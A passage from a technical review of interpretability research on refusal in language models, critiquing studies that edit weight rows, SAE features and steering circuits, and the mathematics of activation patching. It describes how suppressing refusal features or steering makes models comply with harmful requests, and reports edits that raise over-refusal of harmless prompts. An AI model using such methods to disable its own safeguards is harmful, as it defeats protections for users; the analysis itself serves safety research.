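Each row's final score compares 64 pairs of harmful and benign prompts, using percentile ranks within each layer:

$$s_i = \text{rank}\big(c_i(D_{\text{harm}})\big) - \text{rank}\big(c_i(D_{\text{benign}})\big) - \lambda\, \text{rank}(\ell_i).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the row's importance for predicting ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score protects important rows. The highest-scoring rows promote compliance with harmful requests more than with benign ones and matter little for predicting ordinary text. Eswar and colleagues set these rows to zero and count refusals.

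The table shows the results for LRP on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Each control rate is based on three layer-matched random selections.

| Harmful prompts about | Rows removed | Refused, selected rows | Refused, random rows (mean) | Refused, random rows (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.386 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.360 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
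| Medical matters | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Legal matters | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

The selected rows outperform all three controls in all five categories. With three controls, the smallest possible p-value for a single category is $1/4$, but the same result in all five would be unlikely by chance. Some of the advantage comes from tuning, because the researchers tried 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and the number of rows and kept the one with the most refusals within set limits on benign refusals and perplexity. The controls used only that combination. Neighbouring settings gave rates within about 0.1 to 0.2 of the best, so tuning cannot explain the whole difference.

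A more serious weakness of the controls is that removing random rows itself lowered refusal. The unedited model refuses 48.8% of the hate prompts, and the gain over it is 0.33, rather than the 0.54 measured against the controls. Random removal probably lowered refusal by breaking the model, since the term with $\lambda$ protects rows that matter for language and the random selections lack this protection. In a separate test on the same chat model, removing 2% of rows at random raised perplexity to 32 and reduced arithmetic accuracy to zero, while removing the rows selected for hate left perplexity at 13.

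This matters most for the medical prompts, which show the largest difference. Removing a random tenth of the rows from the base version of the model raised perplexity from about 11 to more than 20,000. Such a model writes gibberish, which a classifier would not label as refusal. Eswar and colleagues do not give the perplexity of the layer-matched controls, so 0.003 may be the refusal rate of a broken model. A fairer control would choose random rows that are equally important for ordinary text, just as steering studies match null directions on KL divergence.

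Selecting rows by mean activation comes fairly close to such a control. It used the same protection and left perplexity at 13, but the refusal rate on hate prompts fell to 0.124. Mild damage therefore does not automatically cause refusals, although this selection removed only 0.5% of the rows.

The edits are much less specific than they appear in the table. After the edit for hate, the model refused only 0.4% of the matched benign prompts. But the same edit raised refusals from about 30% to 78% on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, and the edit for crime raised them to 88%. These rows may affect the model's response to suspicious wording more than its response to actual harm.

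The edits also reduced the model's accuracy at arithmetic, so the edited rows did not serve only refusal. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.29 after the hate edit, to 0.19 after the crime edit, and to zero after the medical and legal edits.

LRP and integrated gradients both found rows whose removal increased refusals, but mostly different ones. The two methods' top 1% lists shared 6 to 11% of their rows, compared with about 1% for a random list. Removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten comparisons on two smaller Llama models, but on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method did better as often as the other. The best method may therefore depend on the model.

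Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace". The small overlap shows that the selected rows are not unique. But in a redundant system, removing one set should have little effect, and removing either set changed the behaviour. A simpler reading is that complying with a harmful request depends on many rows, and that removing enough of them, whichever they are, makes the model refuse.

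On that reading, the experiment gives more evidence about compliance than about refusal. The selected rows push towards compliance, and removing them shows that the model needs them to comply with many harmful prompts. It does not show why the unedited model already refused 48.8% of hate prompts. Testing that would require removing rows that promote refusal, and the audit deliberately does not test necessity.

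### Harm features and refusal features

Researchers can use features from a sparse autoencoder to study how the steps of a refusal fit together. For example, the word "bomb" might activate features for weapons, which activate features for refusal at the end of the prompt, which then produce the "I" that opens the refusal. Yeo and colleagues test this chain in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They first looked for a small set of features with a large estimated effect on the opening token. Lowering these features made the models answer many harmful requests, and raising them made the models refuse harmless instructions. Lowering them had little effect on Gemma's other abilities, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.2% to 60.1%. The largest loss was in Llama, whose accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 81.7% to 77.6%.

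However, they chose the features separately for each prompt and then measured the effect on that same prompt. They justify this by saying they aim to understand refusal rather than to generalise. That is reasonable for explaining a single refusal, but choosing the best features from a very large dictionary can make almost any method look good. Reassuringly, the search does not always succeed. A simpler version picked features for "creativity" and "programming syntax" in Gemma, and changing these had much less effect.

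To separate harm from refusal, the researchers repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. They called the features that appeared in all seven categories refusal features, of which there were 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. They called the remaining features harm features. They then changed the harm features and measured the suppression rate of the refusal features,

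$$\Delta A = \frac{A(F_R) - A(F_R \mid \text{harm features changed})}{A(F_R)},$$

where $A(F_R)$ is the activation of the refusal features on the closing chat tokens. A rate of 0.48 means that the refusal features lost about half of their activation.

| Model | Suppression, harm features | Suppression, random features | Fall in probability of "I", harm features | Fall in probability of "I", random features |
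|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The random set contained 100 times as many features as the harm set, but it may have had little effect because so few of its features were active. The intervention multiplies each feature's activation by a constant, so an inactive feature stays at zero. In the Gemma SAEs used in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, only about 70 of 65,000 features are active on a typical token, so 100 random features would include about 0.1 active ones on average. That paper uses a stricter control, an equal number of random features that are active on the prompt. Removing these stopped refusal on none of 861 harmful prompts in Llama and on only 5 in Gemma, so the selected features clearly mattered more in that study.

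The random features also differ from the harm features in direction. The search favoured features that point partly along the difference-in-means refusal direction, and the average cosine with it is 0.19 for harm features and 0.23 for refusal features. Pushing a harm feature down therefore also pushes the activation slightly away from the refusal features, even if no later layer computes refusal from harm. If a harm feature and a refusal feature shared nothing but this direction, their cosine would be $0.19 \times 0.23$, or about 0.04, so the direct effect is probably small for one feature. But it adds up over several, and random features do not have it. A better control would use active features with the same cosine with the refusal direction.

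A different comparison gives stronger evidence for the chain. When Yeo and colleagues changed the harm features but held the refusal features at their original values, Llama mostly continued to refuse. This is the expected result if harm features act mainly through refusal features, because holding the refusal features fixed blocks that path. In Gemma, the harm features had more effect of their own, and they suggest that some of these features influence the output directly.

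The evidence for the causal link is stronger than the evidence for the features' names. A feature counts as a refusal feature because it appears in every category, but a general feature for danger would too. Llama's refusal features include one whose automatic label refers to violence and the consequences of conflict, and another labelled as advertising and promotional content. The chain may therefore run from specific to general signs of harm, with refusal coming later.

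The intervention may also have changed the harm features too much. It set them to negative values rather than zero, and an SAE's activations are never negative in normal use. The model may therefore respond differently than it would to a prompt that merely lacks the harmful concept. A matched prompt such as the cake request could provide a more natural comparison, by showing whether the refusal features fall by a similar amount when the harm features are inactive.

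Ablation can also mislead because some refusal features become active only when others are removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, 77 of 110 selected features in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter. Leaving the inactive features out of the ablation reduced the share of harmful prompts on which ablation stopped refusal from 70% to 43% in Llama and from 33% to 12% in Gemma. A test that removes only active features would therefore underestimate how much the active ones contribute to an ordinary refusal.

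It is less clear that the newly active features are a backup system for refusal. In Llama, 74% of them became active on special formatting tokens, nearly always the one that marks the start of the text. Yeo and colleagues exclude this token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and, in their view, uninformative. Many of the features also have labels about punctuation or programming. Some may respond to the unusual state the ablation creates and have no role in refusal when the model runs normally.

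### The circuit that carries steering

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour, but observing the change reveals little about how it reaches the output. Cheng and colleagues trace its path through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. They describe a model as a graph whose nodes are attention and feed-forward components. An edge $(u, v)$ carries the output of $u$ to a later component $v$, and a circuit is a set of edges that connects the steered layer to the output.

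Testing each edge separately by activation patching would take too long, so they estimate its effect with integrated gradients. The unsteered run is the baseline, and the path gradually increases the strength of the steering vector $s$:

$$\text{effect}(u, v) \approx (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{base}}) \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial\, m\big(h + \tfrac{i}{T}\alpha s\big)}{\partial v}.$$

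Here $h$ is the unsteered activation, $\alpha$ is the full strength, and $T$ is 10. The score $m$, from the faithfulness formula given earlier, compares the two models' most likely next tokens. The researchers average the effect over all positions in a response where these tokens differ, so the circuit does not depend on the first token alone.

They then add edges in order of estimated effect until the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the steering effect it recovers, reaches 0.85. Suppose that $m$ is −4 without steering, 6 with steering, and 4.5 when only the circuit carries the steered values. Faithfulness is then $(4.5 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.85$. The circuits that reached this level contained 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen, which is 8 to 11% of each model's edges.

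They also ran the reverse test, in which only the edges outside the circuit carried the steered values. Faithfulness was then close to zero at every circuit size. The circuit as a whole is therefore necessary and largely sufficient for the effect of steering, but this does not show that every edge in it is necessary.

Random circuits with twice as many edges recovered less than 10% of the effect. This baseline is easier to beat than it looks, because a signal that passes through several edges needs all of them. If a random circuit includes each edge with probability 0.2, it includes all three edges of a given route with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Random circuits could do badly just because they contain few complete routes. Random sets of complete routes, matched by layer and type of component, would be a stronger test of whether these particular edges matter.

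Cheng and colleagues then compared the difference-in-means vector with two vectors learned by gradient descent at the same layer in Gemma and Llama. The three vectors point in fairly different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. But for any two of them, at least about 90% of the edges in the smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one, and the circuit found for one vector also accounted for most of the effect of the others. Two explanations can therefore use different directions and still lead to nearly the same computation, so a low cosine between them does not show that one is wrong.

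The three vectors are not fully independent, however. The researchers trained the two learned vectors using examples of compliance with harmful requests, which they produced by steering the model with the difference-in-means vector. The learned vectors therefore partly reproduce that vector's effects. The researchers also did not trace a vector for any other behaviour. If a vector that makes the model write in French used the same edges, the circuit would be a general route from the middle of the model to its output, with no special connection to refusal.

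The researchers could also set 85 to 96% of the vectors' entries to zero, keeping those with the largest estimated effects, and retain most of the steering effect. Zeroing about 40% of the entries at random made little difference. The random result is less surprising given that a vector that loses a random 40% of its entries typically has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77, with the original, and that directions with much lower cosines had most of the real direction's effect in *SteerCheck*.

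These findings explain steered runs, but an ordinary refusal may work differently. One reason is that the circuits start at the layer where steering is applied, which is layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. They therefore leave out whatever the model does in earlier layers to recognise that a bomb is dangerous. A circuit that explained why the model refuses the bomb request would have to include the path from the word "bomb" to the refusal.

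Attention may also play a different role in steering than in ordinary refusals. An attention component selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. When the researchers froze the selection at its unsteered values, the steering effect fell by only 8.8% on average, while freezing the copied information reduced it by 64%. They conclude that steering depends little on which tokens are selected. But the steering vector is added at every token, so there is little need to copy information from any particular one. In an ordinary refusal, information about "bomb" has to reach the end of the prompt, so the selection could matter much more.

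A direct test would run the model on the bomb and cake requests without steering, let only the circuit's edges carry the difference between the two runs, and compute the same faithfulness score. A high score would suggest that steering uses part of the ordinary route to refusal. The circuits would also need to be tested on new prompts, because Cheng and colleagues extracted and scored them on responses to the same two collections and kept only the prompts on which steering had worked.

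### What the designs establish

All three studies offer evidence about causes, but about causes of different things. The table sets out the evidence for each property.

| Study | Sufficiency | Necessity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eswar and colleagues | Removing the selected rows is enough to cause many more refusals | Untested for ordinary refusals | Better than random rows in the same layers, but with large costs in over-refusal and arithmetic |
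| Yeo and colleagues | Raising the selected features causes refusals of harmless instructions | Lowering them stops many refusals, but uses off-distribution values | Harm features beat random ones, most of which were probably inactive |
| Cheng and colleagues | The circuit recovers 85% of the effect of steering | The other edges recover almost none of it | Better than random circuits, but not compared with circuits for other behaviours |

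Only the work on SAE features tests whether components are necessary for refusals that occur without steering or editing. But it tests a set of features chosen by one method, and mathematical results on intervention tests give further reasons to doubt that such a set is unique.

### When selection and judging use the same words

A test can become partly circular if researchers choose a component by its effect on refusal phrases and then count refusals by looking for similar phrases. A component that controls only the opening words would then pass the test. The direction in Kazei's experiment was similar: it made answers begin like refusals even when they were not refusals.

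The row experiment is the most likely to mistake refusal phrases for actual refusals. Its margin compares the first tokens of refusals and compliant answers, and its refusal rates come from a single classifier that is sensitive to refusal phrases. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that the model is unlikely to be merely imitating these phrases because the edits also increased refusals on SorryBench, a benchmark with 45 categories of harmful request that they had not used for selection. However, the same classifier judged those answers, so a model that had only learned to begin its answers to suspicious requests with "Unfortunately" could also do well on SorryBench.

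The steering study has the same problem for harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues chose the layer and position of their difference-in-means vector partly by the probability of refusal tokens such as "I", then identified refusals of harmless prompts using a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". For harmful prompts they used a safety classifier that judges the content of the answer, so those results depend less on how the vector was chosen.

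Yeo and colleagues selected features by their effect on the probability that the response opens with "I", so the later fall in that probability adds little independent evidence. For their main results, they used a classifier that checks whether the response carries out the harmful request, because they had found that phrase matching counted nonsense, such as "the" repeated many times, as compliance. With phrase matching, an intervention that merely broke the model would have looked like evidence that the features were necessary for refusal.

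Fixing the row experiment would take fairly little work because the edited models already exist. People, or a language model that reads complete responses, could check how many of the 81% of hate responses classified as refusals actually withhold what the user asked for.

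## What mathematics says about intervention tests

The tests in the last section all rest on the inference that if changing part of a model changes its refusals, the model uses that part when it refuses. Mathematical work on interventions shows that this inference can fail even when researchers run the experiment perfectly. A patch can open a pathway that the model never otherwise uses, patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it, and very different vectors can have the same effect.

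### Opening a dormant pathway

Activation patching can copy part of a state instead of all of it. Take a base run, such as the cake request, with activation $h_b$, and a source run, such as the bomb request, with activation $h_s$. If $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ and $v$ is a direction of length one, patching along $v$ gives

$$h_b + (v\cdot\Delta)\,v.$$

The patched activation matches the source run along $v$ and the base run in every perpendicular direction. For the patch to change the output, the two runs must differ along $v$, and later layers must respond to movement along $v$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. A disconnected direction differs between the runs but does not affect later layers. A dormant direction would affect the output but has the same value in both runs. If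 $v$ lies halfway between them, the patch picks up the difference along the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one.

They illustrate this with a network of three neurons:

$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = (0, 2, 1)\cdot h = x.$$

The network copies its input to its output through the third neuron. The first neuron is disconnected because its output weight is zero, and the second is dormant because it is zero for every input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, then $h_b = (1,0,1)$ and $\Delta = (4,0,4)$. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ adds $(2,2,0)$, which gives the state $(3,2,1)$ and an output of $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the source run's output, even though the third neuron, the only one that normally affects the output, still has its base value of 1.

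To look for this in a language model, they gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then gives something to someone. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. DAS trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces the desired output. They searched both the hidden neurons of one feed-forward network and the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

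| What the patch copies | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The second and third rows are their main diagnostic checks. The feed-forward network turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions, the null space of its output matrix, have no effect on anything later. If the learned direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, or if copying the whole state does nothing, the patch probably activated a dormant pathway. Another check compares how well the two parts of the direction separate the two kinds of sentence, since a dormant part should barely separate them. The feed-forward direction failed these checks and the residual-stream direction passed.

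When Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward network's weights with random matrices, the search still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. DAS therefore fails a version of the randomisation test for saliency maps, because it can find a direction for name order in a component that has learned nothing. The researchers expect similar directions in most feed-forward networks that sit between two components exchanging information through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead and checking the result by other means.

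### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the null-space check to the third neuron of the small network, the direction $(0,0,1)$, which everyone agrees is faithful. Removing its null-space part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with this remainder keeps only 20% of the effect, so the check would reject the correct answer.

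The calculation depends on scaling. The remainder has length 0.45, but patching along a direction requires a unit vector. After rescaling, the remainder becomes $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, and patching along it keeps the whole effect, so the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the failure worse, but in this calculation it does not. The illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ has the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of the effect, more than the faithful direction does. The check cannot separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling, because the network has a working pathway in the same layer. The check is more informative in GPT-2's feed-forward network, where copying the whole state has almost no effect.

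Their more general point is sound. Activations vary across inputs in some directions and not others, and this variation need not avoid the null space of the next matrix. A faithful direction can therefore have a large disconnected part, so finding such a part does not show that the direction is an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The percentage in the table can be large even when a patch changes little. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three with an effect of this size would reverse it. The low success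 rate weakens the claim that this direction matters for behaviour, but it does not explain why one direction has an effect of 46.7% when the whole state that contains it has an effect of −8%.

The remaining disagreement is partly about interpretation. The feed-forward network could contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it unlikely, since random weights produce the same result. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The disagreement matters little to someone who wants to know why a model refused a request, because if the two contributions cancel whenever the model runs normally, neither explains the refusal.

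### Activations the model never produces

A patch along one direction combines parts of two runs, and the model may never reach that combination by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a short proof that this can happen. Suppose all natural activations of one class lie in a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, and two of them are at $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$. Copying the first point's first coordinate into the second gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. With enough patches, the same happens for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found that mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and DAS all moved activations in language models away from their natural distribution.

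Interventions that move activations outside their natural range are not always a problem. Grant and colleagues call the movement harmless if it does not affect later computation and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, and they stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A researcher who uses a vector to explain ordinary refusals needs natural activations, but a developer who only wants the same vector to make a model refuse does not.

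It would be convenient if distance from natural activations revealed the bad cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u\cdot h - b),$$

with the threshold $b$ set above the highest value of $u\cdot h$ on any test prompt. The pathways therefore do nothing until an intervention pushes the model past the threshold, and switching them off shows exactly which successes depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures identified these successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others.

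A better test covers what happens after the patch. Liu and Chen reran the model with each later neuron held within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test detected the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

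These experiments also suggest how common the illusion is. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those neurons. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the answer. Training a direction can therefore exploit a dormant pathway if one is available, but ordinary models may have few available. The low figures could be underestimates because the test misses pathways that keep every neuron in range. None of the tasks involved refusal.

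### When a part does more than the whole

In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the learned direction had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole activation that contains it (123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. Let $w$ be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. To first order (for changes small enough to ignore curvature), moving the activation by $u$ changes the score by $w\cdot u$. Copying the whole state moves the activation by $\Delta$, so its effect is $w\cdot\Delta$. Patching along one direction $d$ moves it by $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$, so its effect is $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$.

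Now take a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$. The change $\Delta$ is the sum of its components $(d_j\cdot\Delta)\,d_j$, and therefore

$$w\cdot\Delta = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot\Delta).$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can exceed the whole effect only if the other parts' effects add up to a negative number. For example, if the gradient is $(3,-2)$ and the change is $(1,1)$, copying the whole state moves the output by $3 - 2 = 1$. Copying only the first coordinate moves it by 3, and copying only the second moves it by −2.

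Other directions do slightly better than the first coordinate. For a single pair of runs, the largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + |w|\,|\Delta|\big) = \tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt{26}\big) \approx 3.05,$$

and the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ reaches it. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect will choose this direction. An objective that aims for an effect of 1 can choose the direction of $\Delta$ itself, whose effect is exactly 1. If $w$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, the whole state has no effect at all, but the direction halfway between them still does. This is the dormant pathway again: the disconnected direction is $\Delta$ and the dormant one is $w$.

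A direction for harmfulness can rightly have more effect than the whole state if the two requests also differ in a way that offsets harmfulness. For example, the bomb request might differ from the cake request both in harmfulness, which increases refusal, and in some other respect that decreases it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for this in tasks about singular and plural subjects, where the pairs also differed in the noun. When they changed only whether the subject was singular or plural, the effects of the learned directions still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task.

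Their main experiments cover 90 tasks and fourteen models. They began with the last activation before the output, where copying the whole state reproduces the source run's output exactly and so gives a known reference. DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. With this objective, its effect exceeded the reference in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times the reference, depending on the model. When they kept the same starting points but replaced cross-entropy with a squared error that had the reference as its target, the effect was typically within about 3% of the reference, so the objective produced most of the excess.

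They compared the two kinds of patch at 18,221 locations earlier in the network, across six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Freezing the attention weights removed about three quarters of their total, so these directions work largely by making the model attend to places it would otherwise ignore. The first-order theory is only approximate here, because at 4,894 locations the effect of at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum. The comparison with whole-state patching does not depend on the theory, since both effects are measured.

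This changes how some published results can be interpreted. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, which had seemed to show that DAS isolates concepts better. Another study reported that a sentiment direction had 109.8% of the effect of the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated that experiment, they got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85 to 137%, so the excess over 100% may be noise.

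Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, alone or together with one other region of the sentence, and give its margin of error.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that effect. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as further evidence about the location.
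3. If the whole state has no positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the model uses that location.

They also advise repeating the measurement with attention frozen. In their example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classifies a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". At "sweet" in layer 8, the learned direction and the whole state have almost the same effect, 0.53 and 0.54 of the total. At "cherished" in layer 10, their effects are 0.86 and 0.10, so nearly all of the learned direction's effect is excess.

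Whole-state patching is an imperfect reference because it copies every difference between the two runs, relevant or not, and misses effects that need three or more regions of the sentence together. If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that does not prove the direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has such an effect but passed Makelov and colleagues' other checks.

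The tasks did not include refusal, and the models were base models rather than chat models. Adding a steering vector is also a different intervention, because no source run sets the size of the change. The figures above therefore do not carry over to steering or to ablation. Most refusal directions are differences in means, which is mildly reassuring because these are not trained to increase the effect. On nearly all the tasks inside the network, patching along such a direction gave about 0.88 of the whole-state effect in total.

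Researchers could easily run a comparable test for refusal by copying the whole activation at the end of the bomb request into the cake run, then copying only its component along the refusal direction, and comparing the two effects. The comparison matters most for vectors trained to change refusal, like two of the three that Cheng and colleagues studied. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise a related risk, which they did not test, that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it by a route the model does not normally use and leave the original route intact.

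### Different vectors, same behaviour

Even if a steering vector acts through the model's ordinary mechanism, it may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one vector. Let $o(h)$ be the model's logits when it continues from activation $h$, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each entry of $h$. To first order,

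$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha Jv.$$

If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv$ for any number $\beta$. Steering with any of these infinitely many vectors $v + \beta v_0$ therefore produces the same output as steering with $v$.

The algebra is correct, but the proof needs a $v_0$ other than zero. The Jacobian has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the activation, which by the paper's own figures means about 50,000 rows and 2,000 to 8,000 columns. A matrix with more rows than columns often has no null space. For instance,

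$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends only the zero vector to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the rank could be as high as the number of columns, in which case there is no null space, but argue that in practice the effective rank is much lower.

Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied noticeably, rather than measuring the rank of the Jacobian. They found 57 such directions out of 4,096 in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of the space would look unused in any model of that width. More importantly, a direction along which activations do not vary can still affect the output. In the three-neuron network, the activations vary only along $(1,0,1)$, but the dormant second neuron has the largest output weight.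 Venkatesh and Kurapath say they did not verify that the directions without noticeable variation are the same as those that do not affect the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream that no later component reads and found none.

The Jacobian also depends on the prompt. Equivalent vectors must, by definition, have the same effect on every prompt, so $v_0$ would have to lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Adding a prompt can shrink the set of such vectors but never enlarge it. A vector that did meet this condition would do little harm to the explanation, because it would have no effect on any output and one could drop it.

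Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They did not test refusal. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts and made a second vector by adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to $v$. They then used a classifier to score the responses to 100 new prompts under each vector, and compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation. The average size of $d$ was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

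These values are about what chance would produce, since two independent sets of 100 scores with the same true mean differ by 0.11 on average. But the perturbation may have been too small to matter, because the researchers did not rescale $v$ to length one. If its length were 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one would turn it by less than six degrees, and we would not expect the behaviour to change.

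Another measurement, which used perpendicular vectors as long as $v$, counts against the theory. In Qwen, steering towards truthfulness moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118. A vector in the null space would not have moved them. Across all ten combinations of model and trait, the perpendicular vector moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as steering had.

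Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this is less than the distance between steering with $v$ and steering with a random vector, which was 166 in the same case. However, two unrelated shifts of 113 and 118 should be about $\sqrt{113^2 + 118^2} \approx 163$ apart. The result is therefore expected if the perpendicular vector affects the output about as strongly as the steering vector does.

They also compared $v$ with the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the effect size $d$ between their steered responses never exceeded 0.27 in magnitude. This result is more interesting because the vectors are different, but two vectors can also get similar scores because neither has much effect. The pair with a cosine of −0.54 points in roughly opposite directions, so if steering with one vector makes responses more positive, we would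 expect steering with the other to make them more negative. The tables of effect sizes compare steered responses only with one another. A convincing case for equivalence would also show that responses steered with each vector differ clearly from unsteered responses.

A weaker version of the argument suits refusal better. Most refusal tests record a single score per prompt, such as the probability that the response opens with "I", so the relevant matrix has one row per prompt instead of one per token. With the earlier gradient $(3,-2)$, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(3,3)$ both raise the score by 3, because their difference, $(2,3)$, has no effect on it. Each prompt rules out at most one dimension of such no-effect vectors. With 100 prompts and 4,096 entries per activation, the vectors that leave every score unchanged to first order therefore form a space of at least 3,996 dimensions.

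No test of this kind can single out one refusal direction, however large the effect. This fits the finding that steering vectors with cosine similarities to each other as low as 0.10 act through largely the same circuit. Testing more prompts and scoring more of each response would narrow the set of possible directions. Many of these directions would also change other behaviour, which is a reason to test specificity as well as the refusal rate.

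### Limits on word scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves similar theorems for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

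Suppose two models each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and both output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input. Between these points, model A's output first dips and then rises through 0.5 at the input, while model B's rises above 0.5 and is falling when it reaches the input. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 0.5 in both models. But a slight increase in the feature from its input value raises A's output and lowers B's, so a user cannot tell from the score which will happen.

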